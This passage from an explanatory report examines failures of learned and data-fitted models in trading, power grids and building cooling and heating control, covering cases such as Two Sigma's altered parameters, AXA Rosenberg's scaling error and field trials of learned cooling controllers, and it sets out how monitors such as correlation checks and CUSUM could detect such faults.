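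The survey's weaknesses limit this evidence, and operators in Europe and Asia may be further ahead. Voltage control is a plausible early use because equipment has to respond quickly to local conditions, and engineers can limit how far each device can move. But a company that reports having "deployed" a learned voltage controller may only be displaying its recommendations in the control room, or running it on live data without sending its output to any equipment. Each trial from 2025 and 2026 needs to be checked for who or what carried out the model's instructions, and for how many hours.

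None of the official accounts discussed so far attributes an outage to a learned controller. Official investigators of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 described a cascade of excessive voltages, in which power plants disconnected and the voltage rose further. They did not identify a component fitted to data in any of the controllers, so the blackout cannot count as a case involving a learned controller.

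## Trading models whose parameters changed unnoticed

The grid records contain no documented failure in which learned models led to action, but the hedge fund manager Two Sigma had one. Its models forecast the prices of securities, and the firm used the forecasts to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. For 21 months, at least fourteen models ran with settings that nobody had authorised, and some of the firm's funds made more money than they should have as a result. By contrast, Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the crash of May 2010, both covered under fallbacks, each took less than an hour.

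### How the parameters escaped review

A forecasting model consists of code, which sets out the calculation, and parameters, the numbers that the code uses. Changing a parameter can alter a forecast as much as rewriting the code. The SEC's settlement order of January 2025 describes how Two Sigma came to protect its models' code better than their parameters. The firm had kept parameters in a protected code file, but its machine-learned models outgrew that file, so the firm stored their parameters in a database that many employees could edit. This is a learned case because the order identifies models fitted to data.

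| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Employees begin to warn about the weakness. |
| November 2021 | A modeler, Jian Wu, allegedly begins to alter live models. |
| May 2022 | Someone overwrites parameters by accident, and staff reverse the change before markets open. |
| August 2023 | The firm discovers Wu's changes and suspends him. |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma settles with the SEC. |
| September 2025 | Prosecutors and the SEC bring separate cases against Wu. |

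The accident in May 2022 was a near miss, six months after the alleged tampering began. If staff had compared every live parameter with its approved value that morning, they would probably have found Wu's changes too, but they could undo the accident without checking anything else. The firm also had a ticket system for requests, but nobody reviewed them, so the system could help investigators reconstruct a bad change but couldn't prevent one.

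Two Sigma wanted each new model to add something to the forecasts it already had. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu told the firm his models did this, then changed them so that they effectively copied other models' forecasts. Stempel reported for Reuters that Two Sigma used Wu's models more because it believed they were different. The firm paid Wu $23.5 million for 2022.

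Approval tests would not have caught changes made after a model's release, and the tests themselves may have been unreliable. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2025) alleges that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the parameters again to hide it. A record of changes is therefore useful only if the people who make the changes cannot edit it.

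Accounts of the discovery differ. Stempel reports that in 2023 employees noticed unexpectedly high correlations between Wu's models and others, while the SEC's order attributes the discovery to database monitoring. One check may have led to the other, but an engineer choosing what to monitor would want to know which came first.

Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The firm and an affiliate agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, and the firm repaid clients for their losses. Wu faces criminal charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the SEC has also filed a civil case. These are allegations, and prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when announcing the charges. The dockets in the federal court in Manhattan (25-cr-00413 and 25-07573) would show any later arrest, plea or judgment. Wu had sued Two Sigma for defamation in December 2023,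 and the case ended in 2024, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

### Why returns did not reveal the change

Some funds gained over $400 million and others lost about $165 million, compared with what the firm would have expected without the changes. (West Side Spirit gives $450 million and $170 million.) Together, the funds did at least $235 million better than expected. The firm's total returns would therefore have shown an improvement, if anything, which few firms investigate as thoroughly as a loss.

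Even the funds that lost out would have had trouble noticing. Returns vary so much that a small change in a model's quality takes a very long time to show. Suppose a fund's annual return has a standard deviation of *σ* and a change to its model lowers the average return by *δ*. After *T* years, the standard error of the measured average is *σ*/√*T*. For the loss to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, the fund needs

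*T* = (2*σ*/*δ*)² years.

With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a loss of 2 points a year, that is 100 years. Over the 21 months that Wu's changes lasted, the loss would have had to be at least about 15 points a year to cross the threshold.

Residuals are less informative here than in demand forecasting, because even a good forecast of a share price is only slightly better than a guess. The $165 million in losses was also measured against what the models would have earned without the changes, which somebody had to calculate because no fund's accounts contained it.

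### What a correlation check would have shown

Comparing forecasts with each other avoids most of this noise. In the example below, two models score five shares from −2 to +2. The fund buys $1 million of a share for each positive point and sells $1 million short (a bet that its price will fall) for each negative point.

| Share | Existing model | New model as approved | New model after change | Actual return |
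|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1% |
| B | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1% |
| E | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1% |

The new model earns $20,000 that day with either set of scores, so its profit does not reveal the change. A check on the range or average of its scores would not reveal it either, because both versions use the same five numbers in a different order. But the correlation with the existing model's scores rises sharply. Since each column of scores averages zero, the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. This is 0/√(10 × 10) = 0 for the approved version and 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9 for the altered version.

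The change also affects how much the fund trades. When the models disagree, their positions partly cancel, and the fund needs $8 million of positions to follow both. After the change it needs $12 million. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes similarly caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

Five shares are too few for a reliable check, since a correlation of 0.9 could arise by chance. With 1,000 independent shares, the correlation between two unrelated forecasts would typically differ from zero by about 0.03. Shares in the same industry tend to move together, so 1,000 real shares might provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, but the typical chance correlation would still be 0.14. A jump from 0 to 0.9 would stand out on the first day. The announcements of the charges do not give the correlations at Two Sigma, so the real change may have been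 harder to spot.

The correlation check has to use live forecasts, because one done during approval would have described the model before the alleged changes and might have relied on misleading test data. A rise in correlation would still need investigation, since two unaltered models can become more alike when a single piece of news dominates the market. The check also misses changes of scale. If every score from the new model doubled, the fund would take positions twice as large, but the correlation would stay the same.

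### Alteration or drift?

Somebody changed the models at Two Sigma, which distinguishes the case from drift, where the model itself stays the same. The two can look alike from the outside, because in both cases a model passes its tests and then stops behaving as its owners expected.

An investigator can tell whether a model has only drifted or has been altered by running the approved parameters on the same live inputs. The forecasts will match the live model's if it has only drifted, and differ if somebody has altered it. This test does not depend on market returns, so it can produce a result within a day. It requires a trustworthy copy of the approved parameters, or at least a fingerprint of them (covered under monitors).

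The distinction matters because engineers should repair an altered model by restoring its approved parameters. Retraining it, as they would after drift, might hide the evidence by replacing the altered parameters with new ones.

The models' parameters were moved out of the protected file because the models were so large, and a fitted model's numbers are harder to review than a hand-written formula's. The accidental overwrite showed that the weakness does not depend on dishonesty. Still, this can fairly be called a failure of access control, and a dishonest employee could have altered hand-written trading rules just as easily. The case is little evidence of how accurate learned forecasts are.

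### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

AXA Rosenberg, a California investment manager, had a similar problem with much older technology. Its models ranked companies that looked undervalued, a separate risk model estimated how much a portfolio might vary, and an optimiser used the output of both. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers made a mistake in the code that connected it to the optimiser.

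*Of percentages, decimals, SEC and Rosenberg* (2011), a finance teacher's blog post, quotes the SEC's explanation. Some parts of the risk model sent decimals and others sent percentages, and the optimiser failed to convert them to the same scale, so it gave too little weight to common-factor risks, the influences that move many shares together. *Risk Management Breakdown at AXA Rosenberg* (Larcker and Tayan, 2013), a Stanford case study, adds that some risk terms were too small by a factor of ten thousand. The two accounts are consistent if those terms were variances, because variances are in squared units and 100² is 10,000.

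To see why this mattered, suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of 100 shares. Common factors give every share a standard deviation of 20%, and events at each company add an independent 30%. In squared percentages, the common risk is 20² = 400, and the company risk averages out to 30²/100 = 9. The portfolio's standard deviation is √(400 + 9), or about 20%. With the error, the common risk becomes 0.04 and the total becomes √9.04, or about 3%, so the optimiser would treat a risky portfolio as very safe.

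The firm had tested the new risk model, but nobody independently checked the programmers' code. Larcker and Tayan explain that the firm's other checks did not help because everybody expected risk to rise. Clients wanted higher returns, so the board had agreed to take more market risk. When the simulations showed more risk, the change looked successful. A better test would have predicted how much the risk should rise and treated a larger increase as a possible fault.

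An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the next version of the risk model with the existing one. According to the SEC, the code had gone into use 26 months earlier, in April 2007. Court papers cited in Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) date the error to January 2007, which would make the gap 29 months. The January date may be when programmers wrote the code.

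The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. The firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet and leave it for the next update, according to the SEC (2011). In October he denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error* reports that the firm corrected the error between September and mid-November. The firm did not tell clients until April 2010. The error stayed in the model for months after a person noticed it, so an incident record should give the time to correction separately from the time to detection.

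The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg repaid them and paid a $25 million penalty, while Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm later paid another $65 million to settle a lawsuit by investors.

As at Two Sigma, the fault was hard to detect from the financial results. AXA Rosenberg managed about $100 billion on average, so the loss was about 0.22% over two years. Larcker and Tayan report that 57% of portfolios were unaffected or had benefited from the extra risk. If the other 43% were of typical size, they lost about 0.5% each, or 0.25 points a year. By the formula above, detecting such a loss would take roughly 1,000 years, even for funds whose returns stayed within about 4 points of their benchmark in most years.

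Many of the firm's funds nevertheless fell into the bottom 40% of their peer group. Such a small average loss can hardly explain that, although some portfolios must have lost much more. InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model* reports that the firm told clients market volatility was to blame. Volatility may well have caused part of the underperformance, but the firm also falsely assured clients that the model was controlling risk correctly.

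AXA Rosenberg is a comparison case because the accounts do not say whether its risk model was fitted to data, and the part that failed was ordinary code that two people had written.

### The losses of August 2007

Volatility was a believable excuse partly because several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds had suffered record losses from 6 to 9 August 2007, four months after AXA Rosenberg's new risk model went into use. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by the 8th and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

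These funds tried to profit from differences between shares, whether the market rose or fell. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying back the shares it had sold short raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further.

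Borrowing made the effect much larger. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money has bought $400 million of shares and sold another $400 million short. If prices move 1% against it on both sides, it loses $8 million, or 8% of its own money. To keep its positions at eight times its remaining $92 million, it has to cut them from $800 million to $736 million, which takes $64 million of trades in the same direction as the ones that caused the loss.

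This was a feedback failure that no single fund could detect from its own model. "We were seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves," Goldman's chief financial officer said (quoted in Khandani and Lo's first paper on the episode, 2007). If returns followed a normal distribution, the chance of such a fall on any given day would be less than 1 in 10^137. Several in a row can only mean that the risk estimates were wrong. Khandani and Lo also quote an analyst named Rothman, who argued that the risk models did not account for quantitative funds themselves having become a crowd.

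The evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions. They instead simulated well-known strategies on public prices and trades. Portfolios based on measures of value, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, declined steadily through July. A simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners lost heavily in the week of 6 August, but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative and ask readers to be sceptical of it.

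Khandani and Lo consider the July decline unremarkable by itself, and Goldman's asset management arm saw no obvious warning signs. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August, so a fund that had closed its positions the day before would have made its losses permanent. A monitor based on losses would have gone off that week, but a manager could not have learned from it whether the model was broken or other funds were selling.

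The fund losses of August 2007 are also a comparison case. The funds may have used fitted models, but Khandani and Lo do not identify any. The strategies they simulated followed fixed formulas and still lost money, so machine learning is not needed to explain the losses.

| Question | Two Sigma | AXA Rosenberg | August 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a component fitted to data? | Yes | Not stated; the faulty part was hand-written | Not stated |
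| Did it act or advise? | Forecasts led to trades; any human check not stated | Advised an investment team | Not stated |
| What failed first? | Control over parameters | Conversion of units | Probably a forced sale by a large fund |
| How long until detection? | 21 months | 26 months | Days |
| Who or what noticed? | Staff, through correlations or database monitoring | Employee comparing two versions | Funds, from their losses |
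| What took over? | Not stated | Nothing until the code was corrected | Funds cut their positions |
| Grade | Learned | Comparison | Comparison |

### What regulators have reported

The SEC brought at least two actions over learned trading models in 2025, both involving Two Sigma. The January order concerned the firm's response to a known weakness. Sanjay Wadhwa, the agency's acting enforcement director, said advisers need stronger compliance programmes as they rely more on models, and that "doing nothing for years is not the answer," according to the trade publication Investment Executive. In the September case, the SEC accused an individual of fraud.

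Neither action penalised anyone for an inaccurate forecast. The SEC (2012) called AXA Rosenberg's penalties its first over errors in a quantitative investment model, but they too were largely for concealment and weak controls. Like other enforcement records, these records are likely to omit learned models that drifted while their owners managed them honestly.

Supervisors' reviews may cover more of those failures. A fuller search would include reports from 2025 and 2026 by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Bank of England, the European Securities and Markets Authority, and two international bodies, IOSCO and the Financial Stability Board. Some incidents in these reports may involve only hand-written rules, which "algorithmic trading" also covers.

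## What field trials of learned cooling control recorded

A building's electricity bill may rise because the summer was hot, because more people came to work or because the controller became less efficient, so bills alone are poor evidence of how well a learned controller works. Most research on learned control of buildings uses simulations, so the best evidence about real buildings comes from a small number of field trials in which researchers measured energy use closely for weeks or months.

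### How the controller chooses a setpoint

Many large buildings use chilled water for cooling. Machines called chillers cool the water, pumps send it around the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Hand-written rules normally determine how many machines run and at what setpoints. A learned controller sets some of these values instead.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller built by Google, its AI company DeepMind, and Trane, which supplies building management systems. Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks trained on past operation predict how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and whether it would break any of 24 limits on quantities such as water temperature.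 The controller discards combinations that would probably break a limit, then applies the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions.

In this simplified example, the water must not get warmer than 45°F (7°C).

| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted water temperature | Power plus penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
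| A | 300 ± 10 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5°F | 310 kW | Allowed |
| B | 280 ± 5 kW | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | 285 kW | Discarded |
| C | 290 ± 30 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 320 kW | Allowed |
| D | 305 ± 2 kW | 43.5 ± 0.2°F | 307 kW | Applied |

Candidate B would use the least power, but its water could reach 45.2°F. A and C have lower predicted power than D, but the controller applies D because the networks' predictions for D differ least. In about 5% of its decisions, the controller instead gives uncertain options a bonus, which would favour C. These decisions provide data about settings it has rarely used.

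### From advice to direct control at Google

Google first used learned cooling as decision support. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) shows a typical test day at a live data centre. Energy overhead fell sharply when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. This is good evidence that the recommendations worked that day, but not that they would work all year.

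The 40% cut applies only to cooling energy. Data centres measure overall efficiency by dividing total energy use by the energy their computers use. Google reported a 15% cut in the overhead, which is the part of this ratio above 1. At a site with a ratio of 1.20, that would lower the overhead from 0.20 to 0.17 and save 2.5% of the site's total energy.

By 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had found carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Over nine months, the energy saved per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%. They credit the growing amount of training data, but the baseline was the sites' historical performance, so weather, maintenance or new equipment could also have contributed.

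Google listed eight safeguards. The system rejected actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, and both the cloud software and the local control system checked each remaining action against safety limits. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could return to the local rules at any time. These are sensible protections against overheating, but none checks whether the system is still saving energy.

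*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence might also fit predictive control. The system is a learned controller either way, since its neural networks were trained on sensor data.

### Savings at two commercial sites

The 2022 trials had a better baseline. One site was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex.

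Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the savings might be larger at a plant with ordinary rules. But savings over a full year may be smaller than those measured, because the trials took place between the warm and cool parts of the year, and the controller saved least in hot weather with high demand, when a plant uses the most energy.

The averaging method could add to this problem, because the researchers weighted each set of conditions by the time spent in it. Suppose a plant saves 20% during 50 hours at 200 kW and 5% during 50 hours at 800 kW. The time-weighted average saving is 12.5%, but the plant has saved 4,000 of 50,000 kWh, which is 8%.

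The controller's objective also covered only the chiller plant. If it saved energy by supplying warmer water, fans elsewhere in the buildings may have had to run faster.

### Faults during the commercial trials

Early versions of the neural networks made predictions that did not depend on the settings they were supposed to evaluate. The hand-written rules had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use with a low average error from the weather and demand alone. Those predictions were useless for choosing between settings. The fault was in the learned model itself, and ordinary residuals would not have revealed it.

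The researchers found the problem by changing one setting in a past example and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. For instance, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy when demand is low and less when it is high. They then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, even though this sometimes increased the average error. They also trained the networks only on data from the learned controller's operation, although they had about ten times as much from rule-based control.

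Some sensor readings also stuck at one value, jumped or were physically impossible, and some sensors used different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, but staff found others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, and the controller learned to compensate for this calibration error by setting the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water in the pipe. This saved energy, but if a technician later corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F too warm until the networks adjusted. Luo and colleagues saw recalibration cause large jumps in readings, but they do not report this failure.

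Building managers had never had to write down every limit in a form that software could use. The final list had 59 limits on settings, as well as the 24 on measurements. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the plant returned to its hand-written rules (covered under fallbacks). In other cases, the hand-written rules led to actions that the limits prohibited for the learned controller. Trane and the researchers then relaxed the limits.

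Trane, DeepMind and Google could switch the controller off if its recommendations worried them, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. Its measure of comfort is whether the controller kept to the managers' limits, and it gives no count of occupants' complaints.

### Learned heating in an occupied house

A university trial in Indiana provides better evidence about comfort. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a learned controller adjusted a heat pump's thermostat from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The controller used a simple physical model of the house and normally updated the model's parameters every night.

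After adjustment for outdoor temperature, the heat pump used 20.9% less energy than under ordinary thermostat control. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3°C, compared with 19.9°C in the baseline period and the 19.5°C the occupants had requested. When the researchers also adjusted for the cooler rooms, the saving fell to 8.0%.

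The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the house was cold, and the controller quickly gave comfort more weight. For the other two, the room was at 18°C, which was both the setpoint and the occupants' stated preference for that time, so an alarm based on the requested temperature would have missed both complaints.

Failures in measuring equipment or outside software services interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. Lost commands are especially harmful to a controller that keeps learning. If it sends a warmer setpoint but the command never arrives and the house cools, it may learn that a warmer setpoint cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

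The model also learned a physically impossible parameter value, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. The researchers suspect that the causes were uninformative data and a mismatch between the power the controller planned and the power the thermostat delivered. The controller still saved energy, so nobody could have found this fault from the electricity meter alone.

### How trial design can inflate savings

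*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers with 206 field tests. Most tested model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan ahead. These models' parameters are often fitted to data, but the review's averages are not specific to learned controllers.

The review found that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings, such as comparing a real building with a simulated baseline, controlling only a few rooms, or running for less than a week. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27% when researchers controlled part of the building and 13% when they controlled all of it. Among the more reliable tests, the average cost saving was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

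Heat that flows between rooms helps explain the difference. If a controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating has to replace it. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, derive the size of the error. When the cost of heat is the same in both areas and changes slowly,

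overestimate / true saving = *α*₁₂ / *α*₁₀,

where *α*₁₂ measures how easily heat flows between the controlled room and its neighbours, and *α*₁₀ how easily it flows between that room and the outdoors. For a room with no outside walls, *α*₁₀ is zero and the whole apparent saving is false.

In one simulation, advanced control of a quarter of a building cut that part's heating cost by $1.83, or 18%, over five days. But it raised the cost in the rest of the building by $1.21, so the net saving was $0.62, about 1.5% of the building's heating cost. Of the review's 80 papers on commercial buildings, in 46 the control did not cover the whole building, and none of those explicitly corrected for heat flow between the controlled part and the rest.

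Short trials can overstate savings because walls and floors store heat. A controller that lets a building cool for three days uses up some of that heat, and the ordinary controller has to replace it after the trial. Reported cost savings averaged 57% in home tests that lasted less than a week and 22% in longer tests.

### Did the savings last?

| | Google data centres | Two commercial sites | Indiana house |
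|---|---|---|---|
| Period of direct control reported | Nine months | Three months each | One month |
| Sensor or data faults | Not stated | Several kinds, not counted | Sensor mismatch and five outages |
| Operator overrides | Possible, not counted | Possible, not counted | Not stated |
| Comfort complaints | Does not apply | Not stated | Three |
| Savings after the reported period | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

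None of these accounts shows whether the savings lasted. At the Indiana house, most of the model's parameters were still changing when the trial ended. The longest test in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues ran for one year. Only 13 of the 104 papers in that review reported anything about the cost or difficulty of installing and maintaining the controllers.

Newer reviews do not fill this gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the 2022 work as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only 11% of reinforcement learning studies of building control had reached real buildings.

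### How a 10% saving can become 2%

Suppose a plant's hand-written rules keep the water that carries heat to the cooling towers at 75°F. A learned controller finds that 70°F is more efficient, because the chillers save more energy than the extra amount the towers use. During maintenance, somebody sets a minimum of 74°F and forgets to remove it.

| Control | Tower water | Towers | Chillers | Total per day | Saving |
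|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 75°F | 150 kWh | 850 kWh | 1,000 kWh | None |
| Learned controller | 70°F | 210 kWh | 690 kWh | 900 kWh | 10% |
| Learned controller with the forgotten limit | 74°F | 162 kWh | 818 kWh | 980 kWh | 2% |

The rooms get the same chilled water in all three cases, so if they were at 72°F, with permitted limits of 68 and 76°F, they stay at 72°F. The controller obeys every limit, including the forgotten one. Its model may predict the 980 kWh exactly, making the residual zero. The fault is visible only in a comparison with the 1,000 kWh the rules would have used (discussed under monitors), or with the 900 kWh the controller used before.

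The extra 80 kWh would cost $12 a day at 15 cents per kWh. A hot afternoon could easily change the bill by more than that, and the plant still uses less energy than it did under the old rules. Nobody in the building has a reason to complain, and the manager has no incident to report.

When a fault affects comfort, people may open a window, put on a jumper, bring in a fan, or assume the building has always been like that. Even if someone complains about a cold office, staff are more likely to change the setpoint than investigate the controller. Data centres and hospitals have less room for error, but their local limits and backup rules are meant to make a failure inefficient rather than dangerous.

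### The Nest thermostat failure

The failure of Nest thermostats in January 2016 was much easier to notice. These thermostats were known for learning a household's routine, but accounts blame the failure on a software update that interfered with battery charging, so it serves here as a comparison case. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016) identifies the update as version 5.1.3, which Nest had sent out in December. According to Green Building Advisor, Nest said thermostats running this version or later might not charge their batteries efficiently and could shut down.

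IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* gives the version as 4.0 instead, and reports that Nest mentioned incompatible boilers and old air filters as possible causes. The company's statement is the better source for the version number.

The bug stayed hidden for about two weeks after the update, according to Nest co-founder Matt Rogers in a New York Times column that NDTV republished as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*. The columnist had set the heating to 70°F (21°C) but woke at 4 a.m. to find the thermostat off and the baby's room at 64°F (18°C). Customers noticed the failure because their homes got cold, and no backup took over. Some had to follow a nine-step procedure to recharge and restart the device. Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers.

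The number of affected homes is unknown. The column calls it "untold", while *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (Higginbotham, 2016) refers to a "select few". The column also describes a customer who had a similar problem in November, which an update sent out in December could not have caused.

The two-week delay is relevant to learned controllers because a test lasting a few days would have missed the bug. But the case doesn't show whether Nest's learned schedules were reliable.

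### Evidence from the developers

Most of this evidence comes from people who developed or sold the controllers. Google published the data-centre results itself, and employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the 2022 paper. The university research is not fully independent either. The Indiana team developed its own controller, and one of its members worked for Trane. The same person co-wrote the review of 104 papers, and the review team had conducted 21 field studies of its own.

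Developers have an interest in large savings, and Khabbazi and colleagues warn that researchers who tune a simulated baseline may unintentionally inflate the savings. Their warning is more credible because it also casts doubt on work in their own field.

But only people with access to the model could have discovered that it ignored its settings, one of the faults listed in the 2022 paper, and publishing this did not help them sell it. The alternate-day comparison also left less room for bias than a simulated or historical baseline. Savings of 9% and 13% are plausible, given that the review's more reliable commercial tests averaged energy savings of 15%.

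The developers' involvement is a bigger problem for judging whether savings last. During the 2022 trials, specialists cleaned the data, repaired the software and renegotiated the limits. An ordinary building may have nobody to do this work. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save in several years. A large commercial plant can afford more of that time, but its owner would still need to know how much of the 9% or 13% remains without the specialists. Repeating the alternate-day comparison two years later, with only the building's usual staff, would measure this.

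## Choosing monitors that would have caught these failures

Repeating a field trial after two years would show whether a cooling controller still saved energy, but by then its owner might have paid for two years of wasted energy. A monitor is a check that runs during normal operation, or before a new version goes live, and alerts somebody when something looks wrong. Catching the failures described so far would require several kinds of monitor, and each kind misses some problems.

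### From a past failure to a monitor

Working from an incident record to a monitor takes five steps.

1. Name what failed first. "The forecast was wrong" is too vague, because a frozen thermometer and an unfamiliar cold spell need different monitors.
2. Find the earliest sign that existed at the time, in data that somebody already had.
3. Choose a monitor that reacts to that sign.
4. Estimate how long it would take to react, and how often it would go off when nothing was wrong.
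5. Decide who will respond and what that person may do without asking permission.

The last step is easy to skip, as it was at FirstEnergy in 2003, when support staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but did not tell the operators. False alarms also cost money. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the choice of when to intervene as a trade-off between a model's reliability and the cost of intervening. Mulayim and colleagues estimated that a day of an engineer's time costs $1,000 or more. If each alarm takes an engineer a day, one false alarm a month costs at least $12,000 a year. The operator of a large cooling plant might accept that cost, but a homeowner would not.

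Hindsight causes the most trouble in step 2, because anyone who knows how a failure ended can find a number that moved beforehand and set the threshold just below it. Khandani and Lo considered the steady losses of value portfolios in July 2007 unremarkable, though they look like a warning now. A fund that sold after every such month would have sold often. It helps to set the threshold using data that exclude the failure, then count the alarms in the ordinary years around it. A rule is also more convincing if someone could have justified it before the incident.

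### Frozen, impossible and half-missing readings

A staleness check raises an alarm when a measurement has not updated for a set time, and a range check raises one when a value is physically impossible. According to PJM, the company in NERC's 2022 lesson set staleness alerts after its state estimator had used measurements that had stopped updating. It set them at 15 minutes for analog readings, such as power flows, and one hour for digital readings, such as whether a breaker is open.

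A fifteen-minute limit on the age of data may be short enough for a person reading a display. A learned controller in a dispatch loop that runs every five minutes would need a shorter limit, because the loop could issue three sets of instructions from old data in fifteen minutes. The check should also use the time the last reading arrived, not the time its value last changed, since a breaker can stay closed for months. The check can still fail if a communications device puts a new time stamp on an old value.

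Neither check would catch a traffic detector that counts only every second car. Smaglik and colleagues recommend continual monitoring of detector health whichever technology an agency buys. An agency could, for example, compare each count with those for the same hour in earlier weeks. If 100 cars normally cross in an hour, random arrivals alone would change the count by about 10 (the square root of 100), so a count of 50 would stand out almost immediately. Real traffic varies more than this, and a school holiday or a closed road could also halve the count. A detector that has been wrong since its installation has no correct earlier counts, so only a comparison with another detector would expose the fault.

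### Has the model seen this before?

Engineers can also measure how far today's conditions are from the training data. The simplest way is to count similar days in the record. A MISO spokesperson told S&P Global that no December day in its historical data came close to the temperatures expected for 23 December 2022. MISO could have made that count as soon as the weather forecast arrived.

Deciding which past days count as "similar" is difficult. PJM's records contained many holidays and many cold days, so separate checks on the date and the temperature could both have passed, even though cold holidays were rare. But if engineers add too many conditions, few or no past days will match. If half of all past days meet each condition, and the conditions are unrelated, only one day in 1,024 would meet ten of them, or about one day in three years of data. Engineers have to pick the few conditions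 that affect demand most.

This monitor indicates that a forecast may be unreliable but not whether it is too high or too low, so the natural response is to hold more reserves. It misses concept drift and stale readings because the inputs resemble the training data in both cases.

Large revisions to a forecast are another early sign. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’* reports that PJM's first forecast for 23 December, made days in advance, was 14% too low. That implies a first forecast of about 117,000 MW, which PJM had raised by some 10,000 MW by 22 December. The published accounts do not include how often PJM's forecasts change that much in an ordinary winter, so it is unclear whether a revision of that size would have made a good alarm.

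### Adding up small errors

Residuals are the most direct evidence that a forecast has become worse, but a lasting error of 1,000 MW is hard to see if ordinary errors are just as large. The cumulative-sum test, usually shortened to CUSUM, adds the errors up. Let *z*ₜ be the residual on day *t*, actual demand minus forecast, divided by the standard deviation of the residuals from a period when the model worked well. Starting from zero, the test calculates

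*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero while the model is healthy. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides, recommends setting *k* to half the bias the user wants to detect, because this gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. For a bias of one standard deviation, *k* is therefore 0.5. A common choice for *h* is 5.

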